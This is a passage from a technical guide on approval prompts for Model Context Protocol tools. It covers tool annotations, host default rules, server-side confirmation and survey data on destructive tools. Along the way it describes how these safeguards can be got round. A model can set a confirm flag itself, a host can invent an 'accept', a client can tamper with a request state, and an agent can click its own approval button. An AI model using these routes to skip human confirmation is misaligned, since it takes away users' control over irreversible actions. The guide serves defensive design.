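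Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. An administrator can therefore often tell from a single tool whether a server provides annotations, and plan to classify its tools by hand if it doesn't. Afsar does not present this all-or-nothing pattern as a rule, because an earlier run found four servers that annotated only some of their tools.

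The presence of a hint doesn't show that an author thought about it. Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, which gives 81 possible combinations. In Trofimov and Novikov's survey, 39.9% of all tools had the same combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world). That share fell to 7.3% when the largest publisher was excluded.

`destructiveHint` bears most directly on consent but is the least informative hint. Servers set it on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools they also declare read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and servers declare only 3.1% of all tools destructive. These two figures barely change when the largest publisher is left out.

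In the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues checked in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (about 21%) were destructive, so it would be wrong to conclude that 97% of tools are harmless. The comparison is rough because they used a wider definition of "destructive" and looked at source code instead of remote servers. Still, the difference is large enough to rule out having hosts ask the user only when a server declares a tool destructive.

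### Tools whose effects depend on their arguments

Some tools have no correct set of hints. The Model Context Protocol tools page includes an example called `execute_sql`, which takes a database query as text and runs it. SQL is the standard language for databases, and it can read, add, change or delete data. If the notebook stored its notes in a database, the same tool could run all of these queries:

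| Query | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT title FROM notes` | true | not applicable | not applicable |
| `INSERT INTO notes (title) VALUES ('plan')` | false | false | false |
| `UPDATE notes SET title = 'plan' WHERE id = 7` | false | true | true |
| `DELETE FROM notes WHERE title = 'old draft'` | false | true | true |

The `INSERT` query is additive, but running it twice adds two notes if titles don't have to be unique. The `UPDATE` query overwrites the old title, although running it again changes nothing further. The server can send only one set of annotations for the tool, and it sends them before the model has written any query.

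If a tool can run both `SELECT` and `DELETE` queries, an honest author has to annotate it for the worst call it allows, which means `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: true` and `idempotentHint: false`. These are the defaults, so a host should treat the example on the tools page, which has no annotations, the same way for these three hints. A host that follows them asks the user about every `SELECT` query as well as every `DELETE`.

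The author may instead describe the typical call, particularly if users complain about prompts. With `readOnlyHint: true`, hundreds of harmless queries would run without interruption, but so would the one that deletes every note. There is a milder form of the problem in the documentation of StackOne, which sells integrations for AI agents. Its example configuration gives a tool called `run_query` a fixed `idempotentHint: true`. That would be correct for a tool that only reads data, but a query that inserts a row may not be safe to repeat.

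A host that classifies each query itself, for example by skipping the prompt when the text begins with `SELECT`, can miss destructive queries, because in some databases a `SELECT` query can call a stored function that deletes data. The effects of other tools depend on information the host may not have. For example, `write_file` creates a new file if the path is free and overwrites the existing file if it isn't, so a call with the same arguments can be additive one day and destructive the next.

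Server authors can often avoid the problem by splitting the tool in two. A `query_notes` tool can use a database account that can only read the notes, so the author can mark it as read-only without predicting the model's queries. A separate `change_notes` tool handles everything else and keeps the cautious defaults. The model can still choose the wrong tool, but the database will refuse a `DELETE` sent to `query_notes`.

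Tools that run shell commands are harder to split, because a single line can read one file and delete another. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering whether servers should evaluate some annotations at runtime instead of fixing them in advance. That could let a server classify each query separately, though the host would still need a reason to trust the classification.

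## Setting the approval rule in a host

A host needs a rule for when to show the user a tool call before sending it to the server. The specification leaves this rule to host developers, who have come up with five kinds. Many hosts offer more than one and let the user switch between them, so the default rule matters most.

### Five kinds of rule

The simplest rule is to prompt the user for every call. This rule doesn't depend on annotations, so a dishonest or careless server can't remove the prompt. The user also sees the arguments each time. But even a harmless call, such as listing the notes, triggers a prompt, and people who approve such calls all day may stop reading the prompts.

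A host can instead ask the user to approve each call unless the server's annotations mark the tool as safe. In its account of how it uses its own coding agent, Codex, OpenAI justifies this kind of separation by risk on the grounds that developers should be able to move quickly on low-risk actions, while higher-risk actions should be explicit. If a server has no annotations, its users see a prompt for every call, which gives the server's author a reason to add them. However, one wrong annotation can let a deletion run without a prompt.

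Under a classifier rule, a second language model reviews the call. It can consider the call's arguments and the user's request, which annotations cannot reflect. For example, it could approve a `SELECT` query sent through `execute_sql` but block a `DELETE`, or detect that the user never asked to delete the tax records. But it can be wrong, and when it approves a deletion, no person has made the decision.

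Some hosts use a list to decide which tools need a prompt. This is predictable, and it suits an organisation that has already reviewed its servers. If the list names the tools that need a prompt, a deletion tool that a server adds next week will run without one. If the list names the tools that may run without a prompt, the host will prompt for the new tool until someone reviews it.

The last option is never to prompt. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe developers who build autonomous agents, treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. This is reasonable for an agent that works on a disposable copy of files. It gives the notebook little protection, because a sandbox around the agent doesn't stop a remote server from deleting notes in its own database. In VS Code, the sandbox restricts terminal commands but does not cover every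 tool, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

### What 41 open-source hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues selected 41 open-source hosts, favouring the most-starred projects in each category. Of these, 25 are applications (coding agents, chat applications and workflow platforms) and 16 are agent SDKs. They examined each application in interactive use after a fresh installation, and each SDK in the minimal use its documentation describes.

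An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP tool call through a fixed version of each host's source code. A second agent, from a different vendor, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for all 20. The researchers also ran seven of the hosts against their test notebook server, and the approval behaviour matched the trace every time. These live runs are stronger evidence than the agreement between the agents, because two agents could misread the same code in the same way.

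| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Prompts the user (7) | Continue, Crush, Gemini CLI, Jan, Kimi Code CLI, VS Code, Zed |
| Decides from annotations (1) | Codex CLI |
| Lets a classifier decide (1) | Qwen Code |
| No approval step, applications (16) | 5ire, AnythingLLM, Chatbox, Cherry Studio, Cline, Dify, Goose, Hugging Face chat-ui, Kilo Code, LibreChat, LobeHub, n8n, opencode, Open WebUI, OpenHands, Witsy |
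| No approval step, SDKs (16) | Agno, AutoGen, crewAI, DSPy, fast-agent, Google ADK, LangChain MCP adapters, LlamaIndex, Mastra, mcp-use, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK, Pydantic AI, Semantic Kernel, smolagents, Vercel AI SDK |

A few hosts only partly match their row in the table. VS Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only and for servers that run in a sandbox, and Crush exempts five tools that belong to Docker's MCP gateway. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the prompt with a classifier.

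Three of the applications without an approval step have narrower checks. LobeHub prompts for shell commands on a blacklist and for paths to credential files. Cherry Studio prompts for listed tools on one preset server, which is off by default. Kilo Code prompts only in its plan and ask modes. None of these checks would stop a call to `delete_note` on a server the user has added.

Eight of the 11 applications that run in a terminal or a code editor have some kind of approval rule, but only one of the other 14, Jan, does. Someone who manages a notebook from a general chat application is therefore less likely to see a prompt than a programmer is. Coding agents have long run shell commands, so perhaps their developers already had a prompt that they could extend to MCP.

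These counts describe popular open-source projects, not all hosts. Yao and colleagues chose the projects deliberately, not at random, and they give a small desktop application the same weight as VS Code. Users and administrators can also make the default settings stricter or looser.

### A wider survey of client applications

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, dropped projects with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to pick out the MCP hosts from about 7,000 candidates. A smaller model then read up to 20 relevant files from each host and recorded which controls the host had. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 98.3% of cases on 50 hand-labelled hosts, and in 96.5% on a further random sample of 30.

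They found a blocking approval step in 638 of the 1,714 applications that they could classify on this point, or 37.2%, while 77.2% had a setting that let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. This setting is a weaker control, because a tool that the user has enabled runs without further approval. The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was this setting plus logging, with no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither the setting nor an approval step.

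Hosts handle approval differently. For example, ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user can close only by allowing or cancelling the call, while NextChat logs the call and runs it.

Majeed and colleagues' 37.2% is the share of applications whose code contains an approval step. Yao and colleagues found a similar share, nine of 25 (36%), but counted only applications where that step runs under default settings. Both studies include 5ire, a desktop chat application. Majeed and colleagues describe it as asking for confirmation before each tool call, while Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default path. A setting or a change between versions could explain the difference.

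The samples also differ. Almost a third of the applications in the larger study are developer tools or infrastructure, such as proxies between other programs, and some of these may never have a user at a screen. The 37.2% is therefore best read as the share of applications that can ask for approval, and the share that does so in a new installation is probably lower.

### The Codex CLI rule applied to five tools

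Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, is the only host of the 41 that decides from annotations by default. According to the trace by Yao and colleagues, it prompts before an MCP call unless the tool qualifies for one of two exemptions:

- The read-only exemption covers tools annotated as read-only and not destructive.
- The closed-world exemption covers tools annotated as non-destructive and closed-world, meaning that they don't reach external systems.

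OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if the server also marks it as read-only. The table applies this rule to five tools.

| Tool | Annotations from the server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false` | Runs under the read-only exemption |
| `delete_note` | None | Prompts |
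| `add_note` | `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: false`, `openWorldHint: false` | Runs under the closed-world exemption |
| `send_email` | `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: false`, `openWorldHint: true` | Prompts |
| `delete_note`, wrongly marked | `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: false`, `openWorldHint: false` | Runs under the closed-world exemption |

The search tool would also run without approval if it searched the web, because the read-only exemption doesn't depend on `openWorldHint`. The deletion tool has no annotations, so Codex CLI uses the cautious default for each missing hint and prompts for approval.

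`add_note` needs two accurate hints to avoid the prompt. If its author sets `destructiveHint: false` but forgets `openWorldHint`, the tool counts as open-world and the user sees a prompt for every new note.

The email tool shows why the rule uses `openWorldHint`. Its developer can honestly call it non-destructive, but Codex CLI still asks for approval because the tool reaches the outside world. This protection depends on what the developer considers outside. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that "external" might mean anything beyond the company network or anything beyond the local machine. A developer could reasonably set `openWorldHint: false` for an internal messaging tool, and Codex CLI would then send messages to colleagues without asking.

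The wrongly marked deletion tool has the same annotations as `add_note`, so a rule based on annotations has to treat the two alike. The wrong `destructiveHint` removes the prompt only in combination with `openWorldHint: false`, which is accurate for a notebook. An author who gets `destructiveHint` wrong therefore exposes users to more risk by filling in the other hints correctly than by leaving them out.

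OpenAI has changed this rule. A tool marked both read-only and destructive used to run without a prompt, until *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) reversed that in February. The approval function in that version still required no approval when a tool had no hints, which is the mistake of reading a missing `destructiveHint` as false.

In July, Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026) still listed unannotated tools as running without a prompt in Codex's `auto` mode. That contradicts the trace by Yao and colleagues and may reflect older code. Anyone who relies on the rule should test their own version with a harmless, unannotated deletion tool.

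Vaughan's article is mainly about a stricter setting, which OpenAI added in July 2026. In `writes` mode, Codex runs read-only tools and prompts for everything else. The following lines make it the default for connected apps:

```toml
[apps._default]
default_tools_approval_mode = "writes"
```

With this setting, only `search_notes` in the table runs without a prompt. The wrongly marked deletion tool now triggers a prompt, but so does every call to `add_note`. Codex also doesn't reuse approvals in this mode, so agreeing to delete "old draft" doesn't cover a later deletion of "tax records 2025".

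Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a contrasting setting, `destructive_enabled = false`. When an administrator applies it to an app, Codex refuses to run any of the app's tools that carry a destructive hint. The wrongly marked deletion tool stays available because it has no such hint.

### Whether annotations drive prompts

In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers said that "the most common use of annotations today" was to drive confirmation prompts. Yao and colleagues found that a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts they studied; the exceptions were Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Some of the 39 prompted with or without the hint, and the rest didn't prompt in either case. Both statements can be true, though they seem to conflict.

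The maintainers were comparing the uses of annotations with each other, and they reported that no MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation or shows annotations in its approval prompts. Triggering approval prompts could therefore be the most common use of annotations even if only a handful of hosts did it.

The finding also concerns only the destructive hint. VS Code prompts for `delete_note` whether or not the server marks it as destructive, so that hint has no effect. But VS Code skips the prompt for `list_notes` if the server marks it as read-only, so annotations there influence prompts only by removing them. Because VS Code and Codex have many users, annotations may affect a larger share of prompts than of hosts.

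In a notebook server, `readOnlyHint: true` on `list_notes` may therefore save users some prompts, while `destructiveHint: true` on `delete_note` will rarely add one. The destructive hint is still worth setting because it is accurate and has no downside, but it does not replace a confirmation.

### Defaults in widely used products

VS Code starts GitHub Copilot sessions with Manual permissions, which require confirmation for any action the user's settings don't already approve. The user can switch to Assisted permissions, in which a language model reviews each call and the user decides on any it doesn't approve, or to Allow all, which removes confirmations. An organisation can block some of these levels. Sessions that work in a separate copy of the code, called a worktree, always use Allow all.

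Interactive sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283, both in the terminal and in VS Code. In this mode, according to Anthropic, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The classifier blocks calls it flags as dangerous, whereas VS Code's judge refers them to the user.

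Users who want to decide for themselves can set `permissions.defaultMode` to `manual`. They can also stay in auto mode and add an "ask" rule for a particular tool. Anthropic states that Claude Code checks these rules before it runs the classifier, so an ask rule for `delete_note` still prompts the user.

The ChatGPT desktop app has a similar set of choices. According to OpenAI, its "Ask for approval" mode allows work inside the current workspace and pauses before going beyond it. Auto-review and full access appear in the permissions menu only after the user enables them in the app's settings. OpenAI defines these modes in terms of files, commands and internet access, so it isn't obvious how they treat a deletion on a remote notebook server. A company that connects such servers to ChatGPT should test this by asking it to delete a note that nobody needs.

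The evidence for Cursor and the Claude Desktop app is indirect. Yao and colleagues classified 25 open-source applications from their source code and seven closed-source ones, including these two and Claude Code, from their documentation. Adding the seven lowered the share of host and tool pairs without enforced approval from 60.7% to 47.5%. A fall of this size means that the seven contributed almost no such pairs, so according to their documentation, all of them must either prompt or use a classifier by default.

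The effect of a read-only hint varies between products. VS Code skips the approval prompt for tools that their server marks as read-only. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent investigates before making changes. In that mode, a classifier still reviews calls to these MCP tools by default, unless the user has already allowed the tool, according to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code.

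### "Always allow" and its scope

An approval prompt usually lets the user skip later prompts. A user who clicks "always allow" to delete a note called "old draft" is thinking of that one note, but the saved approval may cover much more.

For shell commands, VS Code can limit a saved approval to the exact command or to commands that begin the same way. For MCP, it lets the user trust a single tool or all tools from a server. According to its documentation, Zed also lets users save approvals for patterns of shell commands, but only for whole MCP tools. Permanently approving `delete_note` therefore approves it for every title. Trusting the whole server is even riskier, because the approval may extend to tools that the server adds later.

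Some hosts limit where or for how long an approval applies. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, limits a saved approval to the current repository or folder, and deny rules override it. Codex can remember an approval for the rest of the session, but only for connector tools that identify their connector (Daniel Vaughan). A session limit is a sensible compromise for a tool such as `add_note`, which the user may call twenty times in an afternoon.

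Users and administrators can also exclude a tool from saved approvals. In VS Code, they set the tool to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`, which removes the option to approve it automatically from the confirmation dialog. The command "Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations" clears all saved approvals, which is useful after a server has changed its tools.

According to Anthropic, if a server sets `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction` in a tool's metadata, Claude Code asks the user to confirm each call to that tool, even when a saved allow rule matches. Claude Code can safely honour this setting even from an untrusted server. But the field is Anthropic's own, so server authors can't expect other hosts to recognise it.

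Organisations have similar control over connectors, the MCP servers that people add to their claude.ai accounts. If an organisation sets a connector's tool to "ask", a program built on Claude Code must get approval for each call to it, even in the mode that otherwise bypasses permissions.

### Runs with no user present

A host that normally prompts the user for approval needs another rule for overnight jobs, when no one is there to answer. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has started non-interactive runs in Manual mode, and Anthropic specifies that it denies calls needing approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them. Before that, some of these runs could start in auto mode, so the same script may behave differently after an upgrade.

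VS Code's Autopilot mode, by contrast, approves all tools and automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work. Once the user has selected this mode, it can delete a note with nobody at the screen.

Codex CLI also refuses, and Daniel Vaughan advises against `writes` mode in automated pipelines because nobody can answer the prompts. He suggests `auto` in a sandbox. This lets the pipeline keep running, but it relies on servers' annotations when nobody is there to catch a wrong one. For a job that uses destructive tools, a refusal is usually better because someone can read the error later and run the step by hand.

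A developer can avoid most refusals by listing the tools that the job needs. With Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, the library for building on Claude Code, the options for a job that only reads and adds notes could look like this:

```ts
options: {
  allowedTools: [
    "mcp__notebook__list_notes",
    "mcp__notebook__add_note"
  ],
  permissionMode: "dontAsk"
}
```

The `dontAsk` mode denies any tool call that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. The two listed tools still run, but a call to `delete_note` fails, whether the model made the call by mistake or followed an injected instruction.

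### Approval in agent SDKs

The maintainers of agent SDKs, and of workflow platforms such as Dify and n8n, leave approval to the people who build applications with their software. Yao and colleagues describe this as a design choice, and there is a good argument for it. The maintainers cannot know whether the finished program will have a screen or anyone watching it, and a built-in approval prompt would hang a program that has neither.

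Of the 16 SDKs in the study, seven have a dedicated approval option: Agno, Google ADK, Mastra, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Pydantic AI and the Vercel AI SDK. Five others let developers run their own code before each call, and LangChain also offers a separate component for human approval.

Leaving the interface to developers doesn't justify running calls when a developer has done nothing about approval. The Claude Agent SDK, which was not among the 16, also leaves the interface to the developer, but in its default mode it denies any call that needs approval and doesn't get it. If a developer forgets about approval, the first deletion fails and they discover the omission, whereas with the other SDKs they may not discover it until a user loses a note.

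The Claude Agent SDK checks each tool call in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents:

1. Hooks, which are functions that the developer adds, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block the tools they name.
3. Ask rules send the call to the application for confirmation.
4. The permission mode may approve the call, for example in the mode that bypasses permissions.
5. Allow rules approve the tools they name.
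6. The application's own approval function, `canUseTool`, decides any call that is left.

Because of this order, a broad allow rule can bypass a developer's own check. Suppose a developer writes a `canUseTool` function that shows the user every deletion, then adds the allow rule `mcp__notebook__*` to stop the prompts for listing notes. The rule covers every tool on the notebook server, so it approves `delete_note` at step 5 and the function never runs. The developer can avoid this by naming only the harmless tools in the allow rule, or by moving the check into a hook, which runs before any rule can approve the call.

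## Asking for confirmation from the server

A server can count what a call will affect before it asks the user. If the model calls a `delete_notes` tool with the filter "older than 2024", the notebook server can show in its confirmation request that 412 notes match, including the tax records. MainWP, whose server manages groups of WordPress sites, uses this approach for deletions. A request to delete inactive plugins first returns a preview of the plugins that would be deleted.

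The server can also ask for confirmation of steps that don't appear in a tool call. Kubernetes MCP Server's *Configuration Reference* describes a server for Kubernetes, which runs applications across clusters of machines. The server's operator can require confirmation for individual requests that a tool sends to the cluster, such as any deletion in the `kube-system` namespace. A single tool call can produce several of these requests, none of which are visible to the host.

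A confirmation requirement is easier to bypass when it applies to a tool than when it applies to an action. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* (2026) warns operators of its database server that if they require confirmation for `delete_document_by_id`, the model can still delete the same document through `run_sql_plus_plus_query` without confirmation. A rule on the deletion itself, like the one for Kubernetes, applies whichever tool the model uses.

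### Five levels of confirmation

Yao and colleagues sort destructive tools into five levels, T0 to T4, by the strongest confirmation the server applies under its default settings.

| Level | What happens when the model calls the tool |
|---|---|
| T0, no confirmation | The tool runs, and has no destructive annotation |
| T1, annotation only | The tool runs, but the server has marked it as destructive |
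| T2, model-settable flag | The tool runs once the model supplies a confirmation argument or token |
| T3, elicitation that fails open | The server asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool |
| T4, confirmation that fails closed | The tool runs only if a person has answered |

The last three look like this in pseudocode, where `ask_user` stands for the whole exchange with the host:

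```python
# T2: model-settable flag
def delete_note(title, confirm=False):
    if not confirm:
        return "Nothing deleted. Call again with confirm=true."
    erase(title)

# T3: elicitation that fails open
def delete_note(title):
    if host_can_ask() and ask_user(title) != "accept":
        return "Nothing deleted."
    erase(title)

# T4: confirmation that fails closed
def delete_note(title):
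    if not host_can_ask() or ask_user(title) != "accept":
        return "Nothing deleted."
    erase(title)
```

T3 and T4 differ by very little code, and they behave identically if the host can relay the question. An author who tests only with such a host won't notice which one they have written.

The T2 flag may not even delay the model, because the tool's input schema lists the `confirm` argument and the model can set it from the start. In tests by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user. The user had requested the deletion, so no harm followed, but the flag had not caused anyone to check it.

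A one-time token is a stronger version of the flag. MainWP's server issues one with each preview and accepts it only within five minutes, for the same operation with the same arguments, so the model can't skip the preview or switch to another target afterwards. But the server gives the token to the same client that must return it, and MainWP warns that a flawed client could misread a hesitant reply as a yes or claim a confirmation the user never gave. Yao and colleagues put such tokens in T2 for this reason.

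Yao and colleagues also use T2 for servers that ask the user for confirmation where the client supports it and otherwise fall back to a flag. CappyLab documents one such server, which accepts a `__confirm` argument from clients without elicitation. Yao and colleagues count confirmation as absent if an operator has to switch it on. Couchbase's server asks for confirmation only for tools the operator has listed, so it would be T0 or T1.

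### A deletion under the July 2026 revision

The exchange begins with the ordinary `tools/call` for "old draft". The server first checks the metadata of that request, where a client that supports elicitation has to declare it:

```json
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
  "elicitation": { "form": {}, "url": {} }
}
```

In form mode the host displays the server's question and returns the answer, while in URL mode the user answers on a web page. An empty `elicitation` object means form mode only, according to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*. If the client supports forms, the server can hold back the deletion and return a question:

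```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently delete \"old draft\" and its 3 attachments?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirmed": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
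            },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "signed-state-from-the-server"
  }
}
```

This result ends the first request. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that before July 2026 that request stayed open while the user decided, which was awkward for services that run on many machines. Now the server can discard its record of the call, because `requestState` contains whatever the server needs to continue.

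The host turns the schema into a form. It has to make clear which server sent the request, offer ways to decline and cancel, and let the user change the answer before sending it. Hosts that support default values should show the form with them already filled in, so if `confirmed` defaults to `true`, the user would see a box that is already ticked.

After the user answers, the client repeats the call under a new `id`:

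```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "arguments": { "title": "old draft" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirmed": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "signed-state-from-the-server"
  }
}
```

The `action` is `accept` if the user submitted the form, `decline` if they refused, and `cancel` if they closed it without choosing. A user can submit the form with the box unticked, which produces `accept` with `confirmed: false`. The server should therefore delete the note only if the action is `accept` and `confirmed` is true.

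The client may also never repeat the call, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* tells servers not to assume that the client will. If the call was to delete a note, this is harmless because the note stays where it is.

The server has to treat the returned `requestState` as if an attacker had written it. Körbächer gives the example of a state that records step 1 of deleting three files. A malicious client changes it to step 2 and substitutes the system's password file, so the server treats the deletion as already confirmed and deletes that file. The specification requires servers to protect such a state against tampering, for example by signing it with a secret key.

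A signature doesn't stop a client from reusing a genuine state for something else. The specification recommends that servers include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates a tool that runs a destructive database migration. The tool signs the cluster name, the script name and the time, and rejects a repeated call that names a different cluster or script or arrives more than five minutes later. The same check in the notebook server would stop an approval for "old draft" from being used for "tax records 2025".

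### What the server learns from "accept"

The host's code puts the answer in `inputResponses`, and the model writes only the `arguments`. In an ordinary host, the model therefore can't answer the question itself, which is the main advantage of elicitation over a flag.

But the host's code can return any answer. The elicitation page defines `accept` as explicit approval by the user, while the page on round trips lets the client gather the requested information "from the user or other sources". Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the sample for the official Ruby library, supplies each answer through a function called `answer_for`, and the developer decides whether that function asks anyone. Runloop's *Type Alias ElicitationHookSpecificOutput* documents a hook that lets a program accept or decline an elicitation. A company might use this hook to decline every request from a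 certain server, but it can also be used to accept every request.

The user doesn't sign the answer to an elicitation request, so the server receives the same message whether the user approved or the host invented the answer. A valid signature on `requestState` proves that the server issued the state earlier, but not that anyone read the question. Elicitation is therefore a good safeguard against a mistaken or manipulated model in an honest host, but not against a host that invents answers. A server's log should record that the host returned `accept` rather than that the user approved, because the server has no way to verify the user's approval.

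### Approval outside the host

In URL mode, the server sends the address of a web page where the user makes the decision. The host has to show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it so that neither the host nor the model can see the page's contents. An `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page. When the client repeats the call, the server checks whether the user has approved the deletion on the page, so a host can't get the deletion approved by inventing an `accept`. If the user hasn't approved it, the server can ask the client to retry later.

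The specification requires URL mode for passwords and payment credentials, which must not pass through the client. A server author can also use URL mode to confirm deletions serious enough to justify taking the user out of the conversation.

A server that uses such a page must verify that the person who opens the link is the one who made the request, for instance by comparing the browser's login with the user's identity in MCP. In the specification's example of an attack this prevents, Alice asks a server for access to an outside service, then tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob logs in, and the server attaches his account to Alice's session. For a deletion, the check also links the approval to a named person, which an `accept` from the host cannot do.

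Servers can provide an approval channel without URL mode. In *kubernetes mcp guard*, a gateway for Kubernetes clusters, the client receives a link and a person approves the change in a signed-in browser session. The approval covers only the exact change the person reviewed. On a Linux desktop, mcdbus can fall back to a system notification with Approve and Deny buttons if the operator enables this. It treats no response as a denial.

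These channels make the server less dependent on the host, but an agent that controls the user's signed-in browser or desktop could press the confirmation button itself. For the most serious actions, the page can require a password or a code from the user's phone.

### When the host cannot relay the question

The specification requires servers to handle a client's failure to process an elicitation, but it doesn't define "handle", so a server complies whether it deletes the note or refuses to.

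The Kubernetes server's `confirmation_fallback` setting defaults to "allow", which lets an action such as a deletion proceed and writes a warning to the log. This would surprise an operator who has written a rule for `kube-system`, because the user sees no question and may read the warning only after the damage is done. The operator can prevent this with one line, `confirmation_fallback = "deny"`, which the project's own example includes.

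The QGIS server does not ask for confirmation by default, even when the host could relay the question. Its developers expect clients to control destructive calls. They turned confirmation off in version 0.11.0, which QGIS (2026) dates to 7 August, because some users were seeing two prompts for one action. Operators can turn it back on by setting `QGIS_MCP_AUTO_CONFIRM=0`. QGIS also lists an earlier fix, in version 0.1.3, for the opposite problem, in which elicitation failed open and calls could proceed without confirmation.

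The complaint about double prompts is fair, but the QGIS default protects users only if the host prompts them, and the server cannot detect whether it does until hosts have a way to declare it. The advantage of the Kubernetes default is that the server still asks for confirmation wherever the host can relay the question.

Harness' *Approvals and safety* describes a server for managing software delivery. If the client doesn't support elicitation, the server blocks deletions but lets the model create, update and execute. Dividing actions by risk is reasonable, but this division is too permissive, since an update can overwrite something and an execution can have irreversible effects. Allowing these actions also contradicts the page's opening statement that the server stops an operation when it cannot get confirmation.

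The best argument for failing open is that a tool that refuses is useless in many hosts, including some that have already asked the user. However, a user whose deletion is refused can usually delete the note in the notebook program, whereas a deleted note may be impossible to recover. Yao and colleagues cite Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a component that cannot confirm an action refuses it. Körbächer also recommends a clean refusal. Refusing should cause fewer problems as more hosts relay questions. For example, Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) announced support for both modes in July.

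### How many servers ask

Yao and colleagues took their sample from 17,554 public repositories in the official registry, all written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They included the 200 with the most stars and drew another 800 at random, then read the code without running it.

An automated search found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 of them as possibly destructive. The researchers excluded 100 that they had used to develop the search and sampled 366 of the rest, oversampling the rarer levels of confirmation. Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, independently classified each sampled tool, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools. The researchers then weighted the results to represent the whole set of repositories and added the destructive tools that the search had missed.

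| Level | Estimated share of destructive tools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| T0, no confirmation | 70% | 43–88% |
| T1, annotation only | 20% | 6.1–44% |
| **T0 and T1 together** | **90%** | **82–95%** |
| T2, model-settable flag | 8.9% | 4.4–16% |
| T3, fails open | 0.2% | Not reported |
| T4, fails closed | 0.5% | Not reported |

The combined figure of 90% is much more reliable than the division between T0 and T1. The search missed 83% of the destructive tools, so the estimate relies heavily on the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full. If any one of those 40 where the search missed tools is left out, the combined figure stays between 87% and 91%, but the division changes more. The figures for T3 and T4 come from only three and five repositories, which is enough to show that such tools are rare but not to estimate how rare.

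Popular servers don't seem to be safer. Among the flagged destructive tools, 43% of those in the 200 most-starred repositories had neither confirmation nor an annotation, compared with 34% in the rest.

Because elicitation is so rare, the researchers also read every repository in the sample that mentions it, 36 in all. In 19 of them, a total of 168 tools elicit before a destructive action by default. These tools do the following when the host cannot relay the question:

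| Behaviour | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fall back to a flag that the model can set | 100 | 60% |
| Proceed | 30 | 18% |
| Refuse | 38 | 23% |

More than three quarters of these tools can therefore run without a person answering the question written into them. A few servers with many tools could distort this share, but the count by repository is similar, with 13 of the 19 containing at least one such tool.

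The two models agreed on the level of confirmation for 95% of tools. Because they could have made the same mistakes, two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. Their joint label matched the models' level for 58. The researchers also edited 20 tools in copies of real repositories so that each had a known level of confirmation, sometimes by hiding the fallback in a separate function. Both models classified all 20 correctly, along with four unedited tools and 30 small servers written for the test.

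These results are strong for the levels, but the models were less reliable at identifying destructive tools. Applying the human corrections to the flagged tools would remove about 12% of the tools labeled destructive. The 95% intervals account for sampling error but not for wrong labels. The study also covers only default settings in public code, so it misses confirmation that operators have enabled, private servers, and servers written in other languages.

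### A procedure for server authors

1. **List the actions that need a person's decision.** Include sending messages and moving money as well as deletion. In MongoDB's *Add user consent for the critical operations*, the developers of its server chose deletions of documents, collections and databases, and also the creation of database users and access-list entries, which delete nothing but can let someone in. Check whether a general tool, such as one that runs queries, can perform the same actions, and put the confirmation where all of these paths meet.

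2. **Find out what the call would do.** Count the affected records or do a dry run, then name the target and the number in the question. If the count has changed by the time the user approves, ask again.

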